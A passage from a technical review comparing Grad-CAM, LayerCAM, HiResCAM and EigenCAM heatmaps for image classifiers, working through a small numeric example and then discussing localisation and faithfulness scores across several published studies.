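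The researchers recommend stopping after three components because later ones often highlighted redundant features and took more time to compute. Three maps can show more of the scene than one, but they still have no class labels, so users have to work out what each one represents.

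## One small example computed with all three methods

This example uses a photograph of a cat and a dog, and a target layer with only four cells in a row, covering the cat's head, the cat's body, the background and the dog. The layer has two channels. The first responds to fur, most strongly the dog's, and the second to pointed ears, mostly the cat's. The gradients below are for the class score "cat". The numbers are invented, so the example shows what can happen but not how often.

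| | Cat's head | Cat's body | Background | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur channel, activation | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Ear channel, activation | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fur channel, gradient | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Ear channel, gradient | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The gradient of −1 means that slightly more fur at the dog's position would lower the "cat" score.

### The calculations

Grad-CAM uses the average of each channel's gradients as the channel's weight. The fur channel's weight is (2 + 1 + 0 − 1)/4 = 0.5, and the ear channel's is 1. The heatmap value at the dog is 0.5 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 3, and the whole map is (4, 1, 0, 3).

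LayerCAM multiplies each activation by the gradient at the same location, after replacing the −1 with zero. The cat's head gets 2 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 7. At the dog, the fur channel adds nothing and the ear channel adds 1. The map is (7, 2, 0, 1).

HiResCAM keeps the −1, so the dog gets −1 × 4 + 1 × 1 = −3 and the map is (7, 2, 0, −3). If the network ends in one linear layer without a constant term, each value is exactly what that position adds to the class score of 6, so the map can be used to check the other methods. Grad-CAM's values add up to 8 and LayerCAM's to 10.

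EigenCAM finds its channel weights from the activations alone. For the uncentred version in Muhammad and Yeasin's formula, the calculation starts from the sums of squares and products of the two channels:

$$O^\top O = \begin{pmatrix} 24 & 10 \\ 10 & 10 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad v_1 \approx (0.89,\ 0.46)$$

The 24 is the energy of the fur channel (4 + 4 + 0 + 16), and the 10 in the lower right corner is the energy of the ear channel. The first principal component accounts for 86% of the total energy. Its weights give the map (3.16, 1.77, 0, 4.01), which peaks on the dog whichever class the user asks about.

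The aitlas code first centres the activations by subtracting the channel means, 2 and 1. This changes the weights to about 0.85 and 0.53 and the map to (1.05, −0.53, −2.23, 1.70). Clipping then removes the cat's body and leaves the head and the dog as two separate patches. If the SVD routine returns the opposite sign, clipping removes the head and the dog instead, and the background becomes the brightest area.

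After clipping the negative values and dividing by the maximum, the maps are:

| | Cat's head | Cat's body | Background | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
| LayerCAM | 1 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.14 |
| HiResCAM | 1 | 0.29 | 0 | 0 |
| EigenCAM, uncentred | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0 | 1 |
| EigenCAM, centred | 0.62 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| EigenCAM, centred, sign reversed | 0 | 0.24 | 1 | 0 |

### Which operation causes which difference

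Each difference comes from a single operation:

| Operation | Where it occurs | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging the gradients | Grad-CAM | The dog rises from 0 to 0.75, compared with HiResCAM |
| Discarding negative gradients | LayerCAM | The dog rises from 0 to 0.14, compared with HiResCAM |
| Ignoring the class | EigenCAM | The dog becomes the brightest area in a map meant to explain "cat" |
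| Centring, then clipping | EigenCAM in common software | The cat's body falls from 0.44 to 0, which separates the head from the rest |
| Reversing the sign, then clipping | EigenCAM in common software | The background becomes the brightest area |

The ear channel has the same gradient everywhere, so averaging doesn't change it. Grad-CAM's error comes entirely from the fur channel. Its average gradient of 0.5 doesn't match the true gradient at any of the four positions, and is too low for the cat and has the wrong sign for the dog. Draelos and Carin traced a similar effect in a real photograph with a 512-channel ResNet-34. Averaging gave more emphasis to some channels that happened to cover more of the object, so the highlighted region grew.

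LayerCAM's error is smaller here because it removes the dog's fur from the map. But it keeps the ears, although the fur outweighs them in the class score.

The number of patches also depends on the threshold. At half the maximum, Grad-CAM and both versions of EigenCAM with the correct sign show the cat's head and the dog as two patches, while LayerCAM shows only the head. At a tenth of the maximum, LayerCAM shows the dog as well.

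### Asking about another class

Suppose the gradients for the class "dog" are (−1, 0, 0, 3) in the fur channel and −1 everywhere in the ear channel. HiResCAM gives (−5, 0, 0, 11), which also adds up to 6, so the network scores the two animals equally. LayerCAM gives (0, 0, 0, 12) and highlights only the dog. Grad-CAM's weights are 0.5 and −1, which give the map (−2, 1, 0, 1), where the cat's body is as bright as the dog. EigenCAM's map is the same as before, and it now looks like a reasonable explanation only because the dog dominates the activations.

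LayerCAM does worse when the image contains almost no evidence for the class. In *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, Cai (2025) computed heatmaps for the class "yellow lady's slipper", an orchid, on a photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer dog. A ResNet-18 had ranked this class least likely for the photograph. Grad-CAM highlighted essentially nothing, while LayerCAM still highlighted the animals.

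The same thing happens in the small example if the orchid's gradients are −1 everywhere in the fur channel and 0.1 everywhere in the ear channel. Grad-CAM's values are (−1.7, −2, 0, −3.9), and clipping them to zero leaves the whole map dark. LayerCAM discards the fur channel and gets (0.3, 0, 0, 0.1), and dividing by the maximum then turns the cat's head full red.

Cai concludes that LayerCAM tends to find prominent objects rather than explain predictions. This describes the orchid map fairly, but is probably too broad as a general claim. Cai made that map at the layer just before pooling, where LayerCAM's weighting by location has no effect. Where gradients differ between positions, as in the "cat" map above, LayerCAM can suppress the wrong animal better than Grad-CAM.

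If the gradients come from the probability after softmax, Grad-CAM shows the difference between the two class maps. In the example, (4, 1, 0, 3) minus (−2, 1, 0, 1) is (6, 0, 0, 2), so the dog's brightness falls from 0.75 to 0.33. Cai proves the general version for any number of classes. If $E^c$ is the Grad-CAM map for class $c$ before the ReLU and $p^c$ is the probability of that class, the map based on the probability is

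$$E^c_{\text{post}} = p^c \sum_{k \neq c} p^k \left( E^c - E^k \right)$$

In the photograph of the tiger cat and the boxer, the map for "tiger cat" also highlighted the boxer when it was based on the class score, but not when it was based on the probability. However, using the probability failed for a photograph that the ResNet-18 labelled "axolotl" with a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$. All the other probabilities were close to zero, and therefore so was the whole map.

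Scaling can fail to restore such a faint map because software has limited precision and often adds a small constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. In aitlas, this constant is $10^{-7}$, so a map with a maximum of $10^{-15}$ stays dark. Cai solves this by taking the gradients of the class score plus the logarithm of the probability. In the example, this gives (7, 1, 0, 4), with the dog at 0.57.

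### How the end of the network changes the map

The "cat" gradients in the fur channel vary from position to position, which can't happen at the last convolutional layer of a network that ends in global average pooling and one linear layer. If such a network had the same average gradients, they would be 0.5 everywhere for fur and 1 everywhere for ears. Grad-CAM, LayerCAM and HiResCAM would then all give (4, 1, 0, 3), and this map would be correct, because the dog would contribute 3 of the 8 points in the "cat" score. Grad-CAM gives the same map for the network in our example, where it is misleading, so a viewer can't tell from the map alone whether it is correct.

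If the network ends in one fully connected layer without pooling, each gradient is a fixed weight for its position. The −1 then means that fur in the fourth position counts against "cat", whichever animal it belongs to, and not that the network recognised a dog. If the dog and the cat's head swapped places, the dog would add 2 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 9 to the "cat" score and the cat's head would add only 1. HiResCAM would correctly show this odd behaviour. Grad-CAM would still give the head 4 and the dog 3, which looks more sensible but hides how the network works. A trained network probably has less extreme weights, since animals appear in many positions in the training images.

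In VGG, the gradients can depend on what is in the image, so a negative gradient at the dog could reflect the dog itself. EigenCAM produces the same map for all of these endings.

### How the target layer changes the map

Moving the target layer by one step can change the map. The activations in the example come from just after a ReLU. Suppose, before the ReLU, the fur channel was −2 at the background, and the ear channel was −1 at the cat's body and −3 at the background. A ReLU passes back no gradient where its input is negative, so the ear channel's gradients before the ReLU are (1, 0, 0, 1).

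LayerCAM and HiResCAM give the same maps as before, because the negative activations have gradients of zero and their products are still zero. But Grad-CAM's weight for the ear channel falls from 1 to 0.5, and its map becomes (2.5, 0.5, −2.5, 2.5), with the dog as bright as the cat's head. The negative activations also enter uncentred EigenCAM's decomposition, so the head's value rises from 0.79 to 0.90 and the body's falls from 0.44 to 0.26.

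Cai compared these two layers in VGG-16 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images using ADCC, a score from 0 to 100. ADCC combines how much confidence the network keeps when given only the highlighted area, how compact the map is and how stable it is. LayerCAM's score fell from 79.6 at the ReLU to 64.1 at the convolution before it, and HiResCAM's fell from 78.4 to 48.6. By the arithmetic above, neither score should have changed. A likely explanation is that PyTorch's standard VGG overwrites the convolution's output with the ReLU's output, which could lead a program to combine activations from before the ReLU with gradients from after it.

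Larger steps also make the grid coarser. If the next layer halved the row to two cells, the cat's head and body would share one cell, and the background and the dog the other. No channel weighting could then separate the dog from the background.

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio et al., 2026) points out that the level of detail needed depends on the task. A dermatologist who needs to judge whether a mole has an irregular border can't use a map that marks only the mole's general area. The paper's method, RefineCAM, multiplies maps from shallow layers by maps from deeper ones to remove noise, and works with any CAM method.

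Finer layers mainly help with small objects. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues measured how often the hottest point of the map fell inside the target, and found that combining layers with different grid sizes improved this by 21 percentage points for the smallest objects but by only 1 point for the largest. They also note that the grid size changes at only a few places in standard networks. Selecting several neighbouring layers may therefore produce maps that all have the same resolution.

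Default settings can hide such differences. For VGG, grad-cam's README suggests using the last feature layer, which in PyTorch's VGG-16 is the final max pooling layer, with a 7 by 7 grid. The original Grad-CAM tests used the last convolutional layer, which has four times as many cells.

### Vision transformers

A vision transformer divides the image into square patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers called a token. Its attention layers then exchange information between the tokens. To apply a CAM method, software arranges the tokens in a grid and treats each entry in a token as a channel. With 16-pixel patches, a 224-pixel image has 196 patch tokens. Many of these models also have a class token, which collects information for the prediction and has no position in the image. The function in aitlas removes the class token and arranges the rest in a 14 by 14 grid. The three methods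 then use the same arithmetic as before.

Many vision transformers compute the class scores from the class token alone. The patch tokens that leave the last block have no effect on the scores, so their gradients are zero. Grad-CAM and LayerCAM therefore produce blank maps at that layer. EigenCAM still produces a map, but the patch tokens it shows can no longer affect the prediction. The grad-cam README suggests using the first normalisation layer of the last block instead, where the patch tokens can still affect the class token through attention.

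The README suggests the same kind of layer for Swin transformers, but these models average all their tokens at the end, much like a CNN with global average pooling. Cai tested both options on the smallest Swin model, Swin-T. The table gives the ADCC scores, with ResNet-50 for comparison. The earlier layer is the first normalisation layer of the last block for Swin-T and the last convolutional layer for ResNet-50. The random maps use a random weight for each channel.

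| | Layer just before the pooling | Earlier layer |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 78.6 | 78.5 |
| ResNet-50, LayerCAM | 76.9 | 77.7 |
| ResNet-50, random | 48.8 | 47.9 |
| Swin-T, Grad-CAM | 75.1 | 29.0 |
| Swin-T, LayerCAM | 74.7 | 25.3 |
| Swin-T, random | 45.4 | 46.5 |

The layer made little difference on ResNet-50, but on Swin-T both methods scored well below random weights at the layer suggested in the README. Domeniconi and colleagues show that a nearly uniform map can score well on ADCC, but a drop of more than 45 points is still hard to dismiss. The three larger Swin models showed the same pattern.

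Cai suspects that attention is too complex for the simple approximations behind these methods. The position of the layer probably matters too, because each block adds the output of its attention layer to the block's original input, which bypasses the normalisation layer. The gradients at the normalisation layer therefore cover only the part of the class score that passes through the attention layer. For Swin models, the layer just before the pooling seems better.

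Normalisation also changes what EigenCAM shows. In a CNN, its map mostly follows how active the layer is at each position. A transformer's normalisation layer gives all tokens roughly the same strength, so the map depends mainly on how closely each token resembles the dominant pattern, which could just as well belong to the background.

### When the maps nearly agree

If background replaces the dog, so that both channels have zero activation there and the fur channel has zero gradient, most of the differences between the methods disappear. All the methods peak at the cat's head and leave the last two positions dark. The cat's body gets 0.33 from Grad-CAM, 0.29 from LayerCAM and HiResCAM, and 0.38 from uncentred EigenCAM. Only centred EigenCAM still fails to highlight the body, because its value there falls slightly below zero after centring.

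The three methods are therefore most likely to produce similar maps when a photograph contains one clear object and the active channels all support the class. But agreement between them is weak evidence that a map is right. They all start from the same activations and treat each cell as describing the part of the image beneath it, so they can all be wrong in the same way.

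## How well the highlighted regions match the object

Common localisation scores measure different things, and some depend on a threshold, so the same two heatmaps can rank in opposite orders on different scores.

### The scores and the threshold

IoU and the Dice score both need a threshold, which turns the heatmap into a region. If $H$ is the set of highlighted pixels and $G$ the set of pixels that people marked, then

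$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|H \cap G|}{|H \cup G|}, \qquad \mathrm{Dice} = \frac{2\,|H \cap G|}{|H| + |G|}$$

IoU and Dice both run from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. On a single image, Dice equals 2 × IoU/(1 + IoU), so the two scores always rank the maps in the same order, and reporting both adds little evidence.

The pointing game score is the share of images in which the heatmap's hottest pixel lies inside the marked area. Energy inside the box is the sum of the heatmap's values inside the marked area, not of their squares, divided by the sum over the whole map. Neither score needs a threshold.

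Suppose an image is a row of ten cells and the object covers four of them. A narrow map has the values 1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3 on the object and 0 elsewhere. A broad map has 1, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8 on the object, 0.6 in the two cells beside it and 0.3 in the other four.

| | Narrow map | Broad map |
|---|---|---|
| IoU, threshold at 20% of the maximum | 1 | 0.40 |
| IoU, threshold at 50% | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| IoU, threshold at 70% | 0.25 | 1 |
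| Energy inside the object | 100% | 59% |
| Pointing game | hit | hit |

The narrow map matches the object better at the lowest threshold, and the broad map matches it better at the other two. Each map matches the object perfectly at some threshold, so choosing the best threshold for each method would give both methods the same score.

Some studies instead keep a fixed share of the pixels, such as the hottest 20%. In the example, both maps would then keep two cells on the object and score 0.5. This rule removes the effect of breadth, but it also limits the score. If an object covers 5% of the image, a region covering 20% can't reach an IoU above 0.25.

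*Region-CAM* shows that LayerCAM's results depend heavily on the threshold. On the VOC 2012 training images, with a 38-layer ResNet, LayerCAM reached a mean IoU of 54.0% at its best threshold and Grad-CAM reached 44.8%. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, LayerCAM scored 26.6% and Grad-CAM 25.6%. At high thresholds, LayerCAM did worse than Grad-CAM. The paper attributes this to different layers responding strongly at different points, which leaves only a few points with high values after merging.

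An average over all thresholds isn't a neutral measure either, because it includes thresholds nobody would use. But the nine-point lead depends on finding a suitable threshold, which usually requires some images with the object's outline marked.

### Face masks

Ornek and Ceylan (2024) compared all three methods and proposed their own in *Improving Explainability in CNN-Based Classification of Mask Images with HayCAM+*. They trained a ResNet-18 to sort photographs into "mask" and "no mask", computed heatmaps on its last 7 by 7 grid, and drew boxes from the heatmaps. They do not state the threshold they used for the boxes.

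| | Grad-CAM | LayerCAM | EigenCAM | HayCAM+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average IoU | 0.1922 | 0.2476 | 0.3386 | 0.3740 |
| Average Dice | 0.3153 | 0.3928 | 0.5003 | 0.5376 |

EigenCAM also had a higher IoU than Grad-CAM and LayerCAM on each of the 13 images for which the paper prints separate scores.

LayerCAM's boxes probably matched the objects better than Grad-CAM's because LayerCAM discards evidence against the class, not because it weights by location. At the last layer of a ResNet-18, LayerCAM differs from Grad-CAM only in dropping the channels with negative weights. Grad-CAM++ does almost the same there, and its average IoU of 0.2472 was nearly identical to LayerCAM's. On several images, the two methods' scores match to four decimal places.

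EigenCAM could have the highest IoU because its map follows the layer's strongest activations, which probably cover much of the mask when the mask takes up most of the photograph. A class-specific map for "mask" may highlight only the part that distinguishes "mask" from "no mask", which lowers its IoU.

The results for HayCAM+ fit this explanation. HayCAM+ adds up the leading principal components that together hold 90% of the variance, without class weights. Its predecessor, HayCAM, used class weights and scored lower, at 0.3487, although it also used a different number of components. In a photograph of one masked and one unmasked face, EigenCAM and HayCAM+ would give the same map for both classes, so their advantage would probably disappear.

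### Polyps

Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco (2026), in *endoExplain*, tested Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and EigenCAM, but not LayerCAM, on 1,000 colonoscopy images with outlined polyps. Their main classifier was an EfficientNet-B0. They took the maps from its final convolutional block and computed the IoU using the hottest 20% of pixels. As a control, they scored the same central blob for every image. They reported separate results for the 172 images to which the classifier gave a calibrated polyp score of at least 0.9.

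| | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM | EigenCAM | Centred blob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images: IoU | 0.126 | 0.219 | 0.269 | 0.253 |
| All images: hottest point outside the polyp | 76.4% | 40.2% | 45.4% | 51.9% |
| High-scoring images: IoU | 0.219 | 0.350 | 0.452 | 0.283 |
| High-scoring images: hottest point outside the polyp | 50.6% | 5.8% | 4.1% | 47.1% |

Across all images, EigenCAM had the highest IoU of the three methods, at 0.269, but this was only slightly higher than the IoU of the blob used as a control. Grad-CAM scored much lower than the blob. Much of EigenCAM's score could come from polyps lying near the middle of the frame, so the score alone is weak evidence that EigenCAM found the polyps.

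EigenCAM did far better on the high-scoring images, although it doesn't use the class score. The blob improved only slightly on those images, so larger or more central polyps can't explain most of the difference. Polyps that the classifier recognised probably also dominated its feature maps.

Of the classifier's 721 positive training images, 702 showed polyps that doctors had lifted with dyed fluid, while the 1,000 test images showed ordinary polyps. In a separate test, the classifier recognised only two of six ordinary polyps. A Grad-CAM map for "polyp" may look poor here because the classifier had little evidence for that class, which is a fault in the classifier rather than in the map.

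The ranking also changed with the network. Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco trained three architectures three times each and tested all nine networks on the same 172 images. The share of images with the hottest point outside the polyp ranged from 10.5% to 93.0% for Grad-CAM, from 2.3% to 65.7% for HiResCAM and from 4.1% to 25.0% for EigenCAM. EigenCAM was the most consistent, but almost any of the three could have ranked first in a comparison on one network.

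### Brain scans and everyday photographs

EigenCAM did much worse in the tests by Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues, who compared all three methods at the deepest convolutional layer of two EfficientNets. They set the IoU threshold at half the maximum. A uniform map would have a lift of 1.

| | Grad-CAM | LayerCAM | EigenCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans: lift | 1.65 | 1.67 | 0.56 |
| Brain scans: hottest point inside the tumour | 19.9% | 30.7% | 12.2% |
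| Brain scans: IoU | 11.8% | 14.7% | 6.2% |
| VOC 2012: lift | 1.53 | 1.37 | 1.02 |
| VOC 2012: hottest point inside the object's box | 89.0% | 84.8% | 55.5% |
| VOC 2012: IoU | 37.8% | 39.8% | 17.1% |

The researchers ran EigenCAM without correcting its sign, which may explain much of its poor result. On the brain scans, the middle half of its lift values ran from 0.00 to 2.68, compared with 0.76 to 2.83 for Grad-CAM. EigenCAM's better maps were about as good as Grad-CAM's, but at least a quarter of its maps put practically no heat on the tumour. Either a wrong sign on some scans or feature maps dominated by something other than the tumour would produce this pattern.

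The size of the target may also matter. The polyps covered roughly 15% of the colonoscopy images, judging by the share of heat that a random heatmap put inside them. The brain tumours covered only about 3% of their images, so they were less likely to dominate the first principal component.

LayerCAM placed its hottest point inside the tumour more often than Grad-CAM did. The difference was greatest for the tiny pituitary tumours, where LayerCAM did so 12.3% of the time and Grad-CAM 1.3%. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues note that LayerCAM was not designed for such a deep layer, so this comparison may understate what it can do.

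On VOC 2012, LayerCAM had a higher IoU than Grad-CAM but a lower lift, which is expected for a broader map when the marked boxes are large.

### The working parts of QR codes

A box around a dog marks where the dog is, but not which parts of it a classifier should use. *CAMBench-QR* (Chakraborty, Dasgupta and Chaurasia, 2025) tested heatmaps on QR codes because the parts of a QR code have known functions. Large squares in three corners, called finder patterns, let a scanner locate the code, and the timing lines between them set the spacing of the grid. The researchers generated the images themselves, so they knew the exact position of every part.

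They tested LayerCAM, Eigen-Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM at the last block of each network, but not EigenCAM or Grad-CAM. Unlike EigenCAM, Eigen-Grad-CAM uses gradients, so its results do not apply to EigenCAM. XGrad-CAM gives more weight to gradients at active cells when it averages them. At the last block of a ResNet-50, where the gradients in each feature map are equal, it should produce the same map as Grad-CAM.

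The table shows which regions the heatmaps highlighted for a ResNet-50, first with only its final linear layer trained on the task and then with the last block trained too.

| Share of the heat | LayerCAM | Eigen-Grad-CAM | XGrad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer trained: outside the code | 1.1% | 0.4% | 6.1% |
| Final layer trained: finder patterns | 16.1% | 13.5% | 26.5% |
| Final layer trained: timing lines | 6.7% | 7.8% | 3.7% |
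| Last block trained too: outside the code | 1.9% | 1.2% | 5.5% |
| Last block trained too: finder patterns | 31.3% | 34.9% | 28.1% |
| Last block trained too: timing lines | 3.6% | 3.7% | 3.3% |

Nearly all the heat fell inside the code, but most of it fell on the ordinary squares that store the data. Training the last block almost doubled the share of LayerCAM's heat on the finder patterns and moved XGrad-CAM from first place to last on that measure, even though the heatmap methods didn't change.

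These shares are hard to interpret on their own because, unlike lift, they ignore how much of the image each part covers. They are also in doubt because, for a ResNet-50 trained with a penalty on heat outside the code, another table in the paper puts 17–19% of the heat there, while the main table gives at most 3.9% for this type of training.

### Aphids and the depth of the layer

Saeidan (2026), in *Few-Shot Hyperspectral Aphid Detection via FastGAN Synthetic Data Generation*, ran LayerCAM at four depths of an EfficientNet that classifies bean leaves as healthy or infested. The shallowest of the four layers highlighted several small areas that appeared to match the aphids. The next highlighted fewer, larger areas, and the two deepest mostly highlighted stems and the overall arrangement of the leaves.

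Saeidan concludes that LayerCAM locates infestations more precisely than Grad-CAM. This is plausible for such small targets, since an earlier layer has a finer grid. But Saeidan judged the maps by eye, reported no overlap score and did not test EigenCAM. The leaves used to compare layer depths were synthetic, so there were no real aphids to check the maps against.

### Whose maps are fragmented

Papers that introduce new methods often describe maps from older methods as fragmented, but this seems to apply more to Grad-CAM and LayerCAM than to EigenCAM. *Med-CAM* (2026) describes Grad-CAM maps of compact skin lesions as breaking into "multiple disconnected blobs". *Region-CAM* calls LayerCAM's regions discontinuous. *Fusion-CAM* (Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues, 2026) attributes "spatially fragmented" maps to noisy and saturated gradients, which EigenCAM doesn't use. Ornek and Ceylan call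 Grad-CAM's maps scattered and EigenCAM's focused.

These descriptions are based on example images or reasoning about gradients, not on counts of disconnected patches, so they don't show how often any of the three methods' maps split. Even Grad-CAM's broad maps can split. If channels with negative weights respond in the middle of an object, the weighted sum there can fall below zero, and the ReLU then sets it to zero, leaving a gap in the map.

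Fragmentation affects some localisation scores much more than others. Suppose an object is ten cells long and the thresholded map misses one cell, which leaves pieces of five and four cells. Comparing the cells directly gives an IoU of 0.9. Many tests instead draw a box around the largest connected piece, which gives an IoU of 0.5.

Fragmentation could be measured directly by counting the connected regions in a heatmap and comparing that count with the number of marked objects. The count would have to be repeated over a range of thresholds, because one region can split as the threshold rises. Several separate patches can be correct when the image contains several objects, such as aphids scattered over a leaf.

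### When each method locates objects better

EigenCAM works best when one conspicuous object covers a sizeable part of the image, as in the face-mask photographs and the polyp images that the classifier scored highly. It's risky for small targets and for telling several objects apart, and it needs software that handles its sign correctly.

LayerCAM seems the better choice for small targets, especially with an earlier layer and a threshold tuned on marked images. Its advantage is less reliable for defects on industrial surfaces, where it scored slightly below Grad-CAM on KolektorSDD and above it on KolektorSDD2.

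Grad-CAM didn't have the highest IoU in either of the studies that compared all three methods. But on the VOC photographs, it had the best lift and its hottest point was the most accurate. This makes it a reasonable choice for showing roughly where a large object of a given class is, when the exact outline doesn't matter.

The polyp and QR-code results suggest that the network can matter as much as the heatmap method, so a ranking from one published test may not hold for another classifier. Users would get better evidence about their own network by testing the methods on a small set of marked images, with a centred blob as a control.

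## Whether the highlighted regions drive the prediction

A heatmap can cover an object well even if the classifier based its decision on something else. Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer (2022), in *Poly-CAM*, describe a network trained to find fractures in X-rays that appeared to rely on the plaster cast. Faithfulness tests are meant to show whether a heatmap would reveal such a fault. Most alter the regions of the image that the heatmap highlights and measure how the class probability changes. Others alter the network and check whether the heatmap changes too.

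### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the deletion and insertion tests in 2018. The deletion test removes pixels in small batches, hottest first, and replaces them with black, grey or a blurred copy of the image. After each batch, the network classifies the altered image again. The score is the area under the curve of class probability against the share of pixels removed. A low score is good because it means the probability fell early. The insertion test starts from a fully blank or blurred image and restores the pixels, hottest first, so a high score is good. Englebert and colleagues changed 224 pixels at a time, which takes 224 steps for an image of 224 × 224 pixels.

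The two tests can disagree about the same heatmaps. Suppose an image of a bicycle consists of ten blocks, two of which contain a wheel. The first heatmap ranks the wheels first and second, and the second heatmap ranks them first and fourth. The probability of "bicycle" is 0.9 when the network recognises one and 0.1 otherwise. Averaging the probability over the ten steps gives:

| | First heatmap | Second heatmap |
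|---|---|---|
| One wheel is enough: deletion (lower is better) | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| One wheel is enough: insertion (higher is better) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Both wheels are needed: deletion (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Both wheels are needed: insertion (higher is better) | 0.82 | 0.66 |

The second heatmap ranks the other wheel too low, but the insertion test won't reveal this if one wheel is enough for the prediction, and the deletion test won't reveal it if the network needs both.

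Both scores depend only on how the pixels are ranked by heat, so squaring every value in a heatmap would make it look much narrower without changing either score. Once only pixels with no heat remain, their order is arbitrary. Xu, Plumbley and Wang (2026), in *Explainable AI in Speaker Recognition*, point out that the later part of a deletion test therefore amounts to random masking.

The main flaw is that the network has never seen images damaged this way, so its confidence may fall because the image looks strange, not because the evidence is gone. Black patches add sharp edges. Blurring the region instead partly avoids this, but Englebert and colleagues warn that even blurred versions do not resemble natural images. Many small holes also create more edges than one compact hole of the same area, so a finely detailed heatmap may get a better deletion score only because it disrupts the image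 more.

Englebert and colleagues ran both tests on 2,000 ImageNet photographs with VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They compared their own multi-layer method, Poly-CAM, with Grad-CAM, LayerCAM and other methods, but not with EigenCAM. They describe Poly-CAM as competitive on these scores and clearly better at locating the features of a class. They think looking at the maps remains the best way to compare methods, but relying on this is risky because of confirmation bias.

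### Average drop

Average drop, the measure from the original Grad-CAM++ tests, needs only one altered image per photograph. One scales the heatmap to between 0 and 1 and multiplies each pixel by its heat, so cold areas turn black and lukewarm areas turn dark. If $p_i$ is the class probability for photograph $i$ and $o_i$ is the probability for its masked version, then over $N$ photographs

$$\mathrm{AD} = \frac{100}{N} \sum_i \frac{\max(0,\ p_i - o_i)}{p_i}$$

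A fall from 0.8 to 0.6 counts as a drop of 25%. If the probability rises, the photograph's drop counts as 0, so gains on some photographs can't offset losses on others. A lower score is better.

Fake-CAM, a deliberately useless method, exploits this measure's bias towards broad maps. As Cai notes, it gives nearly every pixel full heat and so gets an average drop close to zero. A reversed version of the test, in which each pixel is multiplied by one minus its heat and a larger drop is better, does not correct the bias. A map at full heat everywhere leaves a black image, so it gets an excellent score on that test as well.

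Cai's results for ResNet-18 suggest the effect is large. Computing Grad-CAM from the class score plus the logarithm of the probability, instead of the class score alone, improved the average drop from 30.2% to 18.7% and the reversed drop from 42.2% to 51.9%. The average heat per pixel also rose, from 28% to 39% of the maximum. The new maps may be more faithful, but part of the gain on both tests probably comes from highlighting more of the image.

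### ROAD

Another problem with blanking pixels is that the shape of the hole can reveal what was there. A bird-shaped grey hole still gives the network evidence of a bird. ROAD (remove and debias), which Rong and colleagues introduced in 2022, replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, so the outline largely disappears.

Kaczmarek, Miguel and colleagues (2023), in *MetaCAM*, used a version of ROAD that removes the hottest 20% of the pixels, records the network's confidence, and then does the same with the coldest 20% of the original image. They repeated this with 40%, 60% and 80% and averaged the results:

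$$\mathrm{ROAD} = \frac{1}{4} \sum_{p} \frac{C^{p}_{\text{cold}} - C^{p}_{\text{hot}}}{2}$$

Here $C^{p}_{\text{cold}}$ is the confidence after removing the coldest share $p$ of the pixels, and $C^{p}_{\text{hot}}$ is the confidence after removing the hottest share. Confidences of 0.7 and 0.3, respectively, contribute 0.2. A negative score means that removing the cold pixels lowered the confidence more than removing the hot ones.

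EigenCAM got a negative score on a photograph of a dog and a cat when the class was "cat", because its map highlighted the dog. The scores of the eleven methods compared ranged from −0.101 to 0.172.

Kaczmarek and colleagues' method, MetaCAM, combines the maps of several methods and keeps only the pixels with the highest values. It scored 0.393 on the same photograph, but the researchers chose the threshold that gave it the highest ROAD score, whereas the range for the other methods comes from maps without a threshold. MetaCAM still came first when every method had its best threshold. However, adding a map of random noise to the combination raised the score from 0.295 to 0.314, so small differences in ROAD on a single photograph mean very little.

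ROAD reduces the problem of unnatural images but does not remove it, because filling in most of a photograph from its edges leaves a featureless blur. The 20% steps are also coarse. If the decisive spot covers 2% of the image, a map that pinpoints it may score no better than a broad map with the spot anywhere in its hottest 20%.

### What the removal tests found

Larger studies compare the three methods in pairs. *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* compares Grad-CAM with EigenCAM on networks trained in different ways. Standard training teaches a network to produce correct class scores. Contrastive training teaches it to give similar internal descriptions to images of the same class and different descriptions to images of different classes. Because a contrastively trained network produces no class scores, the researchers added a linear classifier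 after training. This also gave Grad-CAM class scores from which to compute gradients, which EigenCAM does not need.

They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and a ResNet-50 on a 50-class subset of ImageNet. Each result is the average of five training runs. The table shows deletion scores at the final convolutional block, and lower scores are better. Triplet training is a contrastive method that compares three images at a time.

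| | Grad-CAM | EigenCAM |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| CIFAR-10, supervised contrastive | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10, triplet | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| ImageNet part, standard | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| ImageNet part, supervised contrastive | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet part, triplet | 0.19 | 0.22 |

On CIFAR-10, the two methods are practically tied. On the larger photographs, Grad-CAM is ahead each time, by 0.01 to 0.03. (The printed formula measures the drop in probability, for which higher would be better, but the paper's text and table treat lower as better, as in the usual deletion test.)

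The type of training affected the results more than the heatmap method did, but the maps of contrastively trained networks are not necessarily more faithful. The researchers suggest that these networks may cope better with damaged images, which would make the test itself more reliable. A network that is less confident about the intact image also starts with a lower curve.

Cai compared Grad-CAM with LayerCAM on twelve networks and all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using the layer just before the pooling. At this layer, LayerCAM differs from Grad-CAM in most of these networks only by ignoring the channels that lower the class score. The table shows percentages for four of the networks, with random channel weights as a control.

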